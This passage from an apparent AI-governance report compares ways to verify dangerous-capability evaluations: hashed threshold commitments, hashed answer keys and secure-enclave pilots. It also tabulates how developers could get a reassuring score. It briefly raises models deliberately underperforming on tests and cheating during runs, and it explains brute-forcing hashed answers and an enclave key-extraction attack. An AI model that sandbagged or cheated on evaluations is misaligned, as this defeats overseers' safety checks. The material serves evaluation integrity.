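A match also doesn't prove that the test came after the commitment. The developer could have run it privately, seen the 58%, published a hash for a 60% threshold, and then run the test again officially. An outside organization could prevent this by withholding the questions from the developer until the hash is public. The developer could also have ignored the rule, reported the wrong score or chosen a poor threshold, and the hash would still match.

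The technique is useful when a developer fears that publishing a threshold would help a model underperform on purpose, or that publishing a scoring guide would reveal hazardous biological information or trade secrets. If the developer commits to the threshold and the guide separately, it can later publish the threshold and show the guide only to a reviewer. Because the developer knows the threshold, it could still tune a model to score below it.

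Making a commitment takes a few minutes, and the register would take little more work, but no leading developer appears to publish hashes of the thresholds for its dangerous-capability tests. In STREAM's invented example, the developer instead sends its conditions to two government institutes before testing. That works just as well if the institutes keep dated copies and answer questions about them, but a public hash lets anyone check the date.

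### Hashed answer keys

Hash functions can also hide a test's answers, as *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes. The test's owner publishes each question with a hash of its answer. A tester hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two hashes match, so anyone can score a model without having the answer key.

Publishing hashes of the answers works badly for multiple-choice questions. An attacker can hash A, B, C and D, compare the results with the published hash, and find the answer in at most four guesses. Adding a random string does not help, because testers need the string to check answers and the attacker can read it too. Even if a question has five options and several may be correct, there are only 31 possible answers to try.

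The owner can choose a deliberately slow hash function. If each calculation takes ten seconds, an honest tester needs 50 minutes to check 300 answers. But an attacker can still try all four options on one question in 40 seconds.

Hashing several answers together makes guessing harder. Ten four-option questions have about a million combinations, and one computer taking ten seconds per combination would need about 121 days to try them all. But a thousand computers would need only about three hours. Scoring also becomes much cruder, because a single wrong answer changes the hash for the whole group. A model that gets 85% of questions right would get all ten right only about 20% of the time, if its errors are independent.

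Hashed answer keys work better for short answers with a huge number of possibilities, such as a long number or a sequence of letters. The test's owner and the tester have to agree on the exact form of each answer, because "50 microliters" and "50 µl" have different hashes. Most advice about a failed experiment has no single correct wording, so a hash can't replace a scorer who understands biology.

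A harder problem is that someone with several plausible answers can use the hash to find out which is right. For a weapon-related question, that confirmation might be what an attacker needs. *Hashmarks* concedes that the method strikes "an imperfect balance" between verifying knowledge and preventing people from acquiring it.

The method therefore guards against contamination better than against information hazards. Publishing hashes keeps an official answer key out of the training data, although other people can still solve the public questions and post their solutions. The method also takes few resources, but no AI company appears to use it for dangerous-capability tests. It would be a poor choice for a test like VCT, where the questions themselves are sensitive and several options may be correct.

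### Secure enclaves

To run a private test, usually either the test's owner sends its questions to the developer's servers or the developer hands over its model, and each side may reasonably refuse. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer chip, lets them run the test without revealing the questions or the model to each other. It keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, so that even the computer's operator should not be able to read it.

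The developer and the test's owner first inspect and approve the program that will run the test. The chip then produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. If the record matches the approved program, the developer releases the key to its encrypted model and the test's owner releases the key to its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed on.

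*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial of this by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, so no commercial model was at risk. AISI hosted a set of biology questions called CAMEL-bio, which was close in subject to a dangerous-capability test. The trial ran on Nvidia H100 chips with OpenMined's PySyft software.

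*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a later pilot with two tests of a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI ran unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

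This shows that the method works with a model whose owner has something to lose, but not yet that it works for testing dangerous capabilities. Both tests concerned harmful content, and Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model from 2025. A test of whether a leading model can carry out a cyberattack may need to run for days and use many chips and internet-like networks, all of them inside the protected area or safely connected to it.

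*Double Blind Evals* describes the protection as a cryptographic guarantee, but it also depends on the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using less than $1,000 of equipment. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators were trying to hide their prompts from the company that controlled the servers. There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts, but for a test with weapon-related questions, both sides might prefer a data center that neither controls.

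Enclaves address contamination, trade secrets and, if the hardware is secure, information hazards. They could have let Epoch test OpenAI's models on its held-out problems without sending OpenAI the questions in readable form. They cost more than hashes because both sides need specialized chips, engineers and time to approve the program. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers' and data owners' material, so such tests may get easier to run.

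An enclave that releases only the final score makes a test harder to interpret, because nobody can read the runs to see whether the model cheated or misunderstood a question. The evaluator would have to get permission to read the responses or include a program, approved beforehand by both sides, that checks for cheating.

### Four ways to get a reassuring score

These methods catch different kinds of misconduct. The table covers a commitment made through a register that allows one entry per test, an enclave running a test whose questions the developer has never had, and a reviewer with AAL-2 access to the developer's records.

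| What the developer does | Commitment | Enclave | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold from 55% to 60% after a score of 58% | Reveals it | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if the records are honest |
| Runs the test five times and reports the lowest score | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if the evaluator counts the runs | Reveals it if the logs are complete |
| Tests a weaker version than the one it releases | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if someone can compare the weights with the released model's | Probably reveals it |
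| Gives the model poor tools | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it unless the evaluator supplies better ones | Reveals it if the reviewer can try better ones |

A commitment and an enclave would together cover the first three rows with fairly little risk of exposing anyone's secrets. The developer could publish a hash of the model weights in the enclave, and an auditor inside the company could check whether it matches the weights of the version that customers use.

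The last row is harder to check because no calculation can show that testers tried hard enough. The signed record from an enclave would be valid even if the model was badly equipped. Somebody with the right expertise has to work with the model, preferably a version without safeguards, and see whether better tools or instructions raise the score. SecureBio could do some of this with the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because OpenAI agreed to provide it.
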